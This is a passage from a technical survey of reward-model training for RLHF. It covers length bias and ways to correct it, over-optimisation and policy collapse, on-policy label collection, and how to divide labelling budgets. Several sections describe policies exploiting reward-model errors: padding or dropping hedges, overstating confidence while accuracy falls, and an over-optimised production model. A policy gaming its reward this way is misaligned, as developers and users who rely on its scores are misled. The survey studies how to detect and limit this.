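*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) may explain why balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. It describes two ways a model can come to rely on a superficial feature. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with real quality, so that the model attributes part of quality's effect to the feature. Balancing removes only the average difference. Both effects depend on how developers gathered the pairs, so adding more pairs from the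 same source removes neither.

Developers can also match the two responses in length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer response was preferred. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite one response to the other's length without changing its meaning. If this reversed a reward model's preference, they added the rewritten pair to the training data with the reversed label. They also paired responses with versions of the same length but worse content. This gave about 412,000 training pairs.

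They then tested a 3-billion-parameter reward model on public votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. That removes most of the bias, but 49.3% is no better than guessing, and the model's average on the first RewardBench was also close to 50% before and after. Yet the policy trained on it had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone can't explain this, because another method produced similarly short answers and won only 12.2% of the time. It is hard to see how a reward model that did so badly on both tests could train a much better policy.

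Training on matched pairs does not directly correct a reward model's length bonus. In the Bradley-Terry formula, two responses of equal length receive the same bonus, which cancels out of the score difference. Retraining the whole network can still overwrite the bonus. When Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the same pairs, accuracy on the short-response votes stayed at 24.8%, which is consistent with the old bonus surviving.

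Ties lower the bonus directly. In Moya and colleagues' method, a tie is a pair of responses with the same content but different surface features. Each response is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so the loss is lowest when their scores are equal. A tie has no effect if the scores are already equal, and its effect grows as they get further apart. In the illustration above, a tie between responses that differ tenfold in length would lower the bonus about ten times as strongly as one between responses that differ twofold.

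The researchers found that ties chosen for their expected effect, or simply for their large score gaps, reduced reliance on superficial features as much as a larger number of random ties did. They tested this on policies trained with DPO, not on separate reward models. The method also assumes that the rewritten response is as good as the original. If padding made it worse, an even split of labels would teach the model not to penalize padding.

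None of these experiments separately tests the effect of collecting new pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, or new pairs that compare a short response with a very long one. The second kind should be especially informative. Suppose people in the illustration are indifferent to length. If 100 annotators each judge a different pair with equal content and a tenfold length difference, about 50 will choose the longer response, but the reward model predicts 76, about five standard errors more. With a twofold difference, the model predicts 59, less than two standard errors above 50.

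### Penalties and regression

A length penalty subtracts points for each token during reinforcement learning, so it needs no new labels. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with one trained without the penalty.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty can replace one bias with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence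 and accuracy did not change when the policy was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already penalize it. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to leave such phrases out.

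Regression can correct the scores after the reward model is trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses a batch of scored responses to estimate how reward changes with length, then removes that trend. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the four newer models then favoured shorter responses. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had been towards longer or shorter responses.

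The trend across prompts partly reflects that some questions need longer answers than others. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning choose between responses to the same prompt, so a length correction fitted across prompts can correct too much or too little. In the retest, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

Fein and colleagues instead find the direction in the reward model's activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, and remove it. In best-of-64 selection, this cut the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised length-adjusted win rates for four of the five models. Most of the same researchers ran both studies, so an independent comparison would be useful. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a term to the reward model's training that makes scores depend less on length. Policies trained with this reward model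 did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Evaluators also use regression to adjust win rates for length, as OpenAI did for its summaries. This keeps a policy from winning comparisons by padding its responses, but it also removes credit the policy deserves if the extra words contain something users need.

### When the longer answer is better

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers shouldn't make reward models neutral about length, because some questions call for more detail than others. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject may want a long answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice probably wants a short one. The paper compares ordinary training, length balancing and an adaptive method on WebGPT. The adaptive model scores length and quality separately, then predicts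 from the prompt how much length should count.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people preferred the longer response | Errors on other pairs | Policy's answer length, relative to before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 32% longer |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 37% shorter |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 15% longer |

The error rates alone don't prove the argument, because Bu and colleagues grouped pairs by which response people chose. Any model that stops using length will therefore make more errors in one group and fewer in the other. Grouping prompts in advance by how much detail they need would be a better test. The policies provide more direct evidence. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy on 45% of prompts and the balanced policy on 25%, with ties on the rest. The adaptive policy beat the ordinary one 37% to 28%. A bias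 towards length in GPT-4o could explain the balanced policy's loss but not the adaptive policy's win, because the adaptive policy's answers were shorter than the ordinary policy's.

Balancing was also less harmful here than in Singhal and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on the same dataset fell to 52.6%. The harm evidently depends on the base model or training details.

### Judging very long responses

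Many reward-model benchmarks contain short responses; those in the first RewardBench average 93 tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose preferred responses average 3,208 tokens. The best reward model was right 74.9% of the time, the same as its score on RewardBench 2, so the result doesn't show that length made the task harder.

A more controlled test varied length while keeping the kind of error the same. The researchers generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each and acceptable statements into the other, one per 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024 used as a judge, became less accurate as responses grew longer and tended to miss errors in the middle. A reward model that outputs a single score performed about equally well at all lengths, though it detected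 errors better near the end.

They also tested whether training pairs need to be long. They divided 30,000 synthetic pairs into four groups by length and trained a separate reward model on each. For models that output a score, response length made little difference to benchmark accuracy. Models that write out a judgement did better after training on longer responses.

This is encouraging for developers who have only short comparisons, but it doesn't rule out the extrapolation problem. Outside the mathematics questions, the preferred responses in the benchmark were on average 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones, so giving longer responses an unjustified bonus would have raised a reward model's accuracy. The experiment also varied the overall length of the training responses, not the difference in length within each pair. AI models supplied the labels for everything except the mathematics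 questions.

Long responses can be hard to judge for reasons other than length. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of answers of about 600 tokens to encyclopedic, scientific and medical questions. A language model wrote the better answer with a reference document and the worse one without it. A standard reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the better answer 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-4o did so 54.1% of the time. Giving GPT-4o tools to look up evidence raised its accuracy to 62.8%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use such tools reached 91.3%.

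Part of that last gain came from familiarity with how the researchers made the pairs, since training another model on these pairs without tools raised its accuracy from 54% to 68%. But GPT-4o improved without such training, which suggests that missing facts, which more long comparisons wouldn't supply, were also part of the problem.

Human annotators have to check facts too, and long responses take much longer just to read. At the pace of de Langis and colleagues' participants, about 315 milliseconds per word, reading two 50-word responses takes about half a minute and reading two 1,000-word responses takes over ten minutes. Annotators could read 20 of the short pairs in the time it takes to read one long pair. They may also miss errors near the end of long responses, since those participants tended to skip that part.

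It is less clear whether long responses lower agreement. They give annotators more to weigh and more chances to overlook something, but the experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed about long research reports almost exactly as often as OpenAI's annotators did about short summaries. The experts were better qualified for their task, which may have offset any effect of length. To measure that effect, researchers would need the same annotators to compare pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers to the same prompts, with similar quality gaps within the pairs.

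## Coverage of the trained model's own outputs

Developers can choose prompts and response lengths before they collect any labels, but they can't choose the responses that a policy will write late in training. Those responses don't exist yet, and they will depend on the reward model's scores, including incorrect scores.

### How a policy collapses

The usual explanation of over-optimisation has four steps:

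1. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely.
2. The policy therefore writes more responses of kinds that were rare in the comparisons.
3. The reward model overrates some of these, and training makes the overrated ones more common still.
4. The score keeps rising while people like the responses less.

The first step is true by design, and OpenAI's summarisation researchers demonstrated the fourth with human judges. The evidence for the second and third steps is less direct.

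*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant that shows the second step. During training, its harmlessness score rose to the high end of the scores in the comparison data, where there were few examples to learn from. To look for the third step, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against the first model only. Both models gave similar scores early in training, but the second gave lower scores later, so training had exploited errors specific to the first model. The test misses errors that the two models share, and there may be many, since the same annotators and language models produced both halves.

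It is harder to show that unfamiliar responses cause the fall in approval. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors on familiar responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what this would do if a score were real quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

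If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so the score overstates the improvement but quality never falls. Quality can fall only if something else is present, such as rare but very large errors, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues expect growing errors to be the main cause, though they didn't test this.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They compared a reward model's scores with those of a larger model used in place of human judges. The two distributions of scores became more alike as the policy's responses approached those in the training data, then moved apart as the policy went further. The explanation predicts this pattern, although other things also change as a policy trains.

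### The first systematic measurement

Measuring how human approval rises and falls takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

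Two formulas fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

gold score after best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score after reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence because d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

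The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method won't necessarily suit the other.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data did not help. The extra pairs came from the same source as the rest, so a larger dataset can delay collapse even without outputs from an optimised policy. A fair test of on-policy data therefore has to keep the number of labels fixed.

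Unlike people's labels, the gold model's were perfectly consistent. The proxies also came from the same family of language models as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its errors. The pattern does extend beyond this setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

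### How far a dataset lets the policy move

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for an idealised case in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data don't distinguish the other responses from average ones, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those compared. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N).

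The two limits should be roughly equal. Too small a K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and too large a K risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached with best-of-n. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The relationship held slightly less closely when a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

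The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. Their smallest dataset had two prompts and their largest had 1,000, so the gains reflect both more labels and wider prompt coverage. All the responses came from one fixed policy. The theory also assumes that earlier labels don't affect which responses are compared next, an assumption that on-policy collection violates.

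### Collecting labels in rounds

In on-policy collection, annotators label each new policy's responses before developers train the next one, a cycle that Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers retrain the reward model on old and new labels together.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic adopted this procedure because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, and an optimised policy should supply more high-scoring responses to label. They trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing with the old one. Optimised policies write less varied responses, so they collected comparisons from several policy snapshots at once. The final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the optimised policies. They attribute the decline to good responses being hard to tell apart.

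Labelled responses sampled from the policy may not include good ones. At an earlier stage of the project, annotators trying to provoke harmful behaviour chose the more harmful of two responses to continue each conversation. The reward model's training data therefore contained many examples of behaviour to avoid, but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Many policies then gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have annotators choose the best response in future.

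Meta collected labels weekly for its Llama 2 chat models, reaching more than 1.4 million comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) says that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change, so Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest version of the policy before each round of tuning. The paper cites earlier research for the drop in accuracy and reports no comparison with a reward model trained only on older data.

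To increase diversity, Meta also drew the two responses in each pair from different versions of the model and varied the sampling temperature. This may have kept some pairs from being too close to judge. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model matched 80.7% of labels when annotators called one response significantly better and 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

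A more recent production account gives figures for how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. Nie and colleagues retrained the reward model for Meta's AI characters as each batch of comparisons arrived. The table shows its accuracy on conversations that annotators read and judged:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
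| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was much less accurate on batches it wasn't trained on. Adding a batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch with almost no loss on older ones, which supports pooling all the labels. But changes in the policy may not be the main reason for the drop. If they were, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, and it didn't. Another possible reason is that each batch had its own mix of users, characters and conversations.

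The same project probably over-optimised version 12 of its public model. The reward model preferred this version to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a week-long test with users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The researchers then set a maximum win rate of 65% under the reward model, with 60% as the ideal, and the next three versions improved engagement again. One failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold, and people can engage more with responses they don't think are better.

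Nie and colleagues tested fresh prompts separately. They started from the same model and ran reinforcement learning on conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions. Training on the fresh conversations gave 10.6% more depth of engagement. The test compared prompts for training the policy, so it doesn't show that the reward model needs fresh labels.

### Separating the reward model's error from the policy's movement

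Two things can make a policy's score misleading: the reward model may be inaccurate even on its own data, or the policy may have moved away from those data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates them:

error in the policy's average score ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

C is a version of the coverage coefficient that uses the square root of the average of (q/p)² over the data, rather than the largest ratio of use to data, q/p. If one kind of response makes up 1% of the data and half of the policy's output, C is about 5, so a typical error of 0.05 on the data could become an average error of up to 0.25 in use.

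C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. A developer can reduce the prompt factor by collecting labels on new prompts and the response factor by sampling from the current policy. In theory, on-policy labels are so valuable because they limit the response factor however far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the current policy wrote a quarter of the labelled responses to each prompt, none of its responses can be more than four times as common in use as in the data, so the response factor is at most 2. This limit weakens once the policy changes again.

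Without on-policy labels, the response factor is at least e^(KL/2). One of OpenAI's final summarisation policies reached a KL of 18 nats, which gives a factor of at least about 8,100. Tang and colleagues measure rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound would be useless at that distance unless the reward model were almost perfect. OpenAI's policies did well at such distances, partly because their data included optimised summaries and partly because reward models generalise better than in the worst case.

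The theory also covers clipping in the KL penalty. Developers often clip the penalty's log ratio at a threshold so that a few extreme responses don't make training unstable. With β at 0.1 and a threshold of 10, a response with a log ratio of 30 gets a penalty of 1 instead of 3. The penalty stops growing past the threshold, so clipping weakens it for the responses whose probabilities have changed most. Sampling more responses doesn't remove this error.

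Tang and colleagues derive a clipping threshold that balances it against random error. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each and 95% confidence, their rule would clip about 6% of responses. They don't derive a rule for how many preference labels to collect.

### Does on-policy data prevent collapse?

Anthropic's best evidence comes from two training runs that used about 44,000 comparisons each and otherwise had the same settings. One used only comparisons from the early models, while the other used equal parts from the early models, best-of-n sampling and optimised policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

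The extra quality therefore didn't come from extra labels. But the prompts for reinforcement learning also differed, because they came partly from each set of comparisons. The mixture produced a better policy over the range tested, but the result doesn't show that it prevents collapse under heavier optimisation.

Wolf and colleagues came closer to testing collapse, in a simulation with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained 70-million-parameter reward models on these labels. They reset the policy to its original state each round. With the first round's reward model, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative.

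In one version of the experiment, the fourth-round reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 labels. It had no more data than the first-round model, yet the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. This is good evidence that labelling outputs from optimised policies can delay collapse, but it comes from only four training runs. The first-round model may also have been easy to improve on, since 1,000 comparisons is fewer than proxies needed to be useful in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

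Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, though this also gave the reward model four times as much data. Every method still led to some over-optimisation, and most gains were small after the third round.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round follows the same curve with a fresh reward model, the final gold score is higher than after a single round by

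β × d × log k

Two rounds add 0.69βd, and four rounds add twice that. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant, although later pairs may be harder to label and therefore less informative.

On-policy labels also can't easily fix a policy that has already collapsed. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then the policy wrote less varied responses, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

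### KL penalties, ensembles and larger reward models

A stronger KL penalty needs no new labels, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. A penalty can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but in these experiments it didn't raise that peak. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Meta's ceiling on win rates also restrains the policy, and it has the advantage of limiting the score directly.

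With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger proxy reward models produced a gold score that peaked higher and declined more slowly. Bai and colleagues also found larger reward models more robust, and the four-round simulation gave better results with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million. Developers with enough computing power can thus gain some of the benefit of extra labels without paying for them, although a larger model's scores for responses unlike any in its data are still guesses.

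Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the models from successive rounds, and also tried taking the lowest score, which penalises a response if any one model scores it low. Averaging was no better than using the latest model alone when the reward models were small. With larger reward models, both methods performed nearly as well as pooling all the labels by the fourth round. An ensemble has to run every model on every response, whereas pooling needs only one model.

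Developers should probably combine these methods with on-policy labels. None of the experiments compares them at equal total cost, so they don't show whether a given sum is better spent on annotators or on a larger reward model.

### How well held-out accuracy predicts the result

Developers would save a lot of computation if they could choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons instead of training a policy against each candidate. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this works. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold score as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold score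 directly.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Based on the Pearson correlation, accuracy accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but two models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality. The relationship may be weaker in practice, because these reward models differed only in label noise, while real ones also differ in coverage, which held-out accuracy can miss.

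Testing reward models on responses from the model to be optimised didn't consistently help. For best-of-n, the rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original test set, whose responses came from many models. For reinforcement learning, it was 0.65, compared with 0.61. But the model produced these responses before optimisation, so the experiment didn't test the kind of response that causes problems late in training.

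The quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy predicted the result best when each test pair contained a high-ranked response and a middling one. For best-of-n, which moves the policy less, pairs with a middling response and a poor one worked better. Collecting more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

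The surest way to check a reward model on the policy's own outputs is to have people compare responses from snapshots of the policy taken at several points in training. Bai and colleagues did this and found that crowd workers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions, even though the policies were improving. They attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses. Such checks are slow and expensive, but each comparison also adds a new preference label for the policy's own outputs.

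## Dividing a labelling budget between agreement and coverage

A developer can spend the rest of a labelling budget on relabelling existing pairs, labelling more pairs of the same kind, labelling kinds of pair missing from the data, or training annotators, which improves every later label. The noise formula allows a rough comparison of these options.

### One label or three

If annotators are each right 83% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. The agreement figures from OpenAI's summarisation project roughly fit these assumptions.

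Suppose N error-free comparisons would be enough to train the reward model. By the noise formula, the developer needs about 2.3N pairs with one label each, or 1.4N pairs with three labels each. The second option takes 4.2N labels. If a label costs c, and a new pair costs k before anyone labels it, the totals are

single labels: 2.3N × (k + c)

majority of three: 1.4N × (k + 3c)

The two are equal when k is about 2.1c, so repeating pays only when a new pair costs more than about twice as much as a label. The break-even price depends on how accurate annotators are:

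| Accuracy of one label | Pairs needed, one label each | Pairs needed, three labels each | Repeating pays if a new pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.3N | 3.1N | 1.0 labels |
| 75% | 4.0N | 2.1N | 1.2 labels |
| 83% | 2.3N | 1.4N | 2.1 labels |
| 90% | 1.6N | 1.1N | 4.1 labels |

New pairs usually cost less than this, because a model can write both responses cheaply and users have often supplied the prompts. Pairs that use expert-written prompts are an exception. If a prompt costs $2 and each label costs $0.50, the developer pays $5.74 per error-free comparison with one label per pair and $4.89 with three. If each prompt is used for four pairs, single labels become cheaper, at $2.30 compared with $2.79 for three.

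Developers can spend less on repeat labels by asking for a third only when the first two disagree. If annotators are 83% accurate, the first two disagree on 28% of pairs, so reaching the same majority takes 2.3 labels on average instead of 3, and the break-even price falls to about the price of one label. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a similar rule with simulated annotators who label images. Collecting no more labels for an image once its label was sufficiently certain let the same budget cover about 23% more images in one comparison and 50% more in another.

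*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017), a paper on image labels, also supports single labels. It proves that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if annotators' accuracy exceeds a threshold. The calculation above has no threshold because it assumes that a model averages out errors across pairs as easily as repeated labels do within one pair.

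### Shared errors, split pairs and test sets

Repeating labels doesn't help when annotators share a mistake, such as favouring copied sentences. Training annotators better can remove such errors, and it also helps with random ones. Raising accuracy from 83% to 90% makes each label worth 47% more according to the noise formula, so a developer could pay up to 47% more per label if new pairs cost almost nothing.

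The best mix of cheap and high-quality labels can depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares labels costing $0.10 with higher-quality ones costing $1, on five tasks that each have two possible answers. Cheap labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and high-quality labels alone were best above that. A likely reason is that the cheap labels had some systematic errors, which limited accuracy however many the researchers bought. These thresholds are specific to those tasks, which were not preference judgements.

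When people are evenly divided over a pair of responses, the majority vote of three annotators is as random as a single label. Labelling the pair several times does reveal the disagreement, which a single label can't, but a developer needs repeated labels on only a sample of pairs to estimate how common such splits are.

Test sets should have more labels per pair, because label errors shrink the measured difference between reward models. The developer also reuses the test set for every candidate model, which spreads the cost of the extra labels. One efficient rule is to collect labels until three agree. At 83% accuracy with independent errors, this takes 3.5 labels per pair on average, never more than five, and gives the right answer 96% of the time.

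The test budget can also be used to compare more responses to each prompt. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the benefit of doing this soon shrank when the budget was limited, and it was not significant for reinforcement learning.

### Which pairs to label

Some pairs teach a reward model more than others. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how much a label should narrow the uncertainty about a model's weights. For a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response, Liu and colleagues give a pair's contribution as

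information = p(1 − p) × Δ Δᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and Δ is the list of differences between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both responses are equally likely to win, and Δ Δᵀ grows as their features differ more. If two responses are nearly identical, the winner is hard to predict, but we learn almost nothing from the label about what people value.

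If the responses differ in only one feature, both factors depend on the score gap, and the following values come from multiplying them:

| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information, relative to the best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

A moderate gap is therefore best in this simple case. Real responses differ in many ways, so a pair can be close overall and still be informative. For example, a curt, accurate answer and a friendly, wrong one might get similar scores, but the label still shows how people trade accuracy against tone.

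Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used this formula to choose pairs in batches. Their rule, D-optimality, picks the batch whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the pairs differ in many directions, so the rule also widens coverage. They compared eight selection rules using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimality gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches, with retraining after each, worked better than larger ones.

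Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues had proposed, improved efficiency in most cases. However, existing reward models supplied all the labels, and a person may find it much harder than a reward model to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with small predicted gaps and spending more of the budget in early rounds, but this advice is also based on simulated labels. The study does not account for how much harder close pairs are for people to judge, and this difficulty can make their labels of little use.

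Wider score gaps between paired responses worked better for training the policy directly with DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained policies on pairs taken from different points of the score distribution. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the preferred response scored two standard deviations above the mean.

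| Position of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the mean | 34.6% |
| At the mean | 47.8% |
| One standard deviation below | 47.7% |
| Two standard deviations below | 48.2% |
| The lowest of the 200 | 42.6% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean. For this model, three quite different gaps did equally well, and only the narrowest gap and the very worst responses did poorly. The advantage of the recommended point was sometimes clearer in other models. DPO also makes the policy imitate preferred responses to some extent, so the best gap for a separate reward model may differ.

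Developers can also widen gaps by having people pick the best of several candidates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, and more pairs with fewer candidates when labels are cheap. It states that finding the best of N takes at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons in total, or seven for eight candidates. People may be able to pick the best of eight pictures at a glance, but with long answers they would do better to label seven separate pairs.

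Another approach is to choose each pair according to earlier results. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items. Their best method for small and medium budgets, Swiss InfoGain, repeatedly pairs items when it is hard to predict which will win. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Above about 15,000 comparisons, comparing every pair of items and counting wins was clearly better. These figures apply to ranking a fixed list. A reward model has to score new responses to new prompts, so concentrating thousands of comparisons on 100 responses would leave most situations uncovered.

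### Using agreement as a measure of strength

Repeated labels also show how strongly people prefer a response, information that a majority vote discards. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank comparisons by strength and train the reward model to reproduce the ranking. For two comparisons, let s₁ be the winner's score minus the loser's where the preference is stronger, and s₂ the same difference where it is weaker. Training maximises

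e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

With reward differences of 2 and 1 in the right order, the loss is 0.72. Reversing the order raises it to 1.53, although the model still picks both winners. Bradley-Terry training would give the same total loss, 0.44, for both orders. The method uses only the order of the preference strengths, so it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately if some people work faster or exaggerate more than others.

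Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, which has four labels for each pair. Ranking pairs by annotator agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Annotators' own ratings of strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times didn't help. MultiPref annotators had to write justifications, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

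Using annotator agreement, the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But at four labels per pair, this would take about 2.8 times as many labels as labelling each pair in the original collection once. The experiment doesn't test whether spending the same money on new pairs would have done better. It does give projects that have already collected individual labels a good reason to keep them.

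### Skywork's attempt at both aims

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company Skywork AI tried to get both reliable labels and a very large collection. Its researchers gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources, without writing new responses, and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That adds up to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, less than half a percent of the pairs kept.

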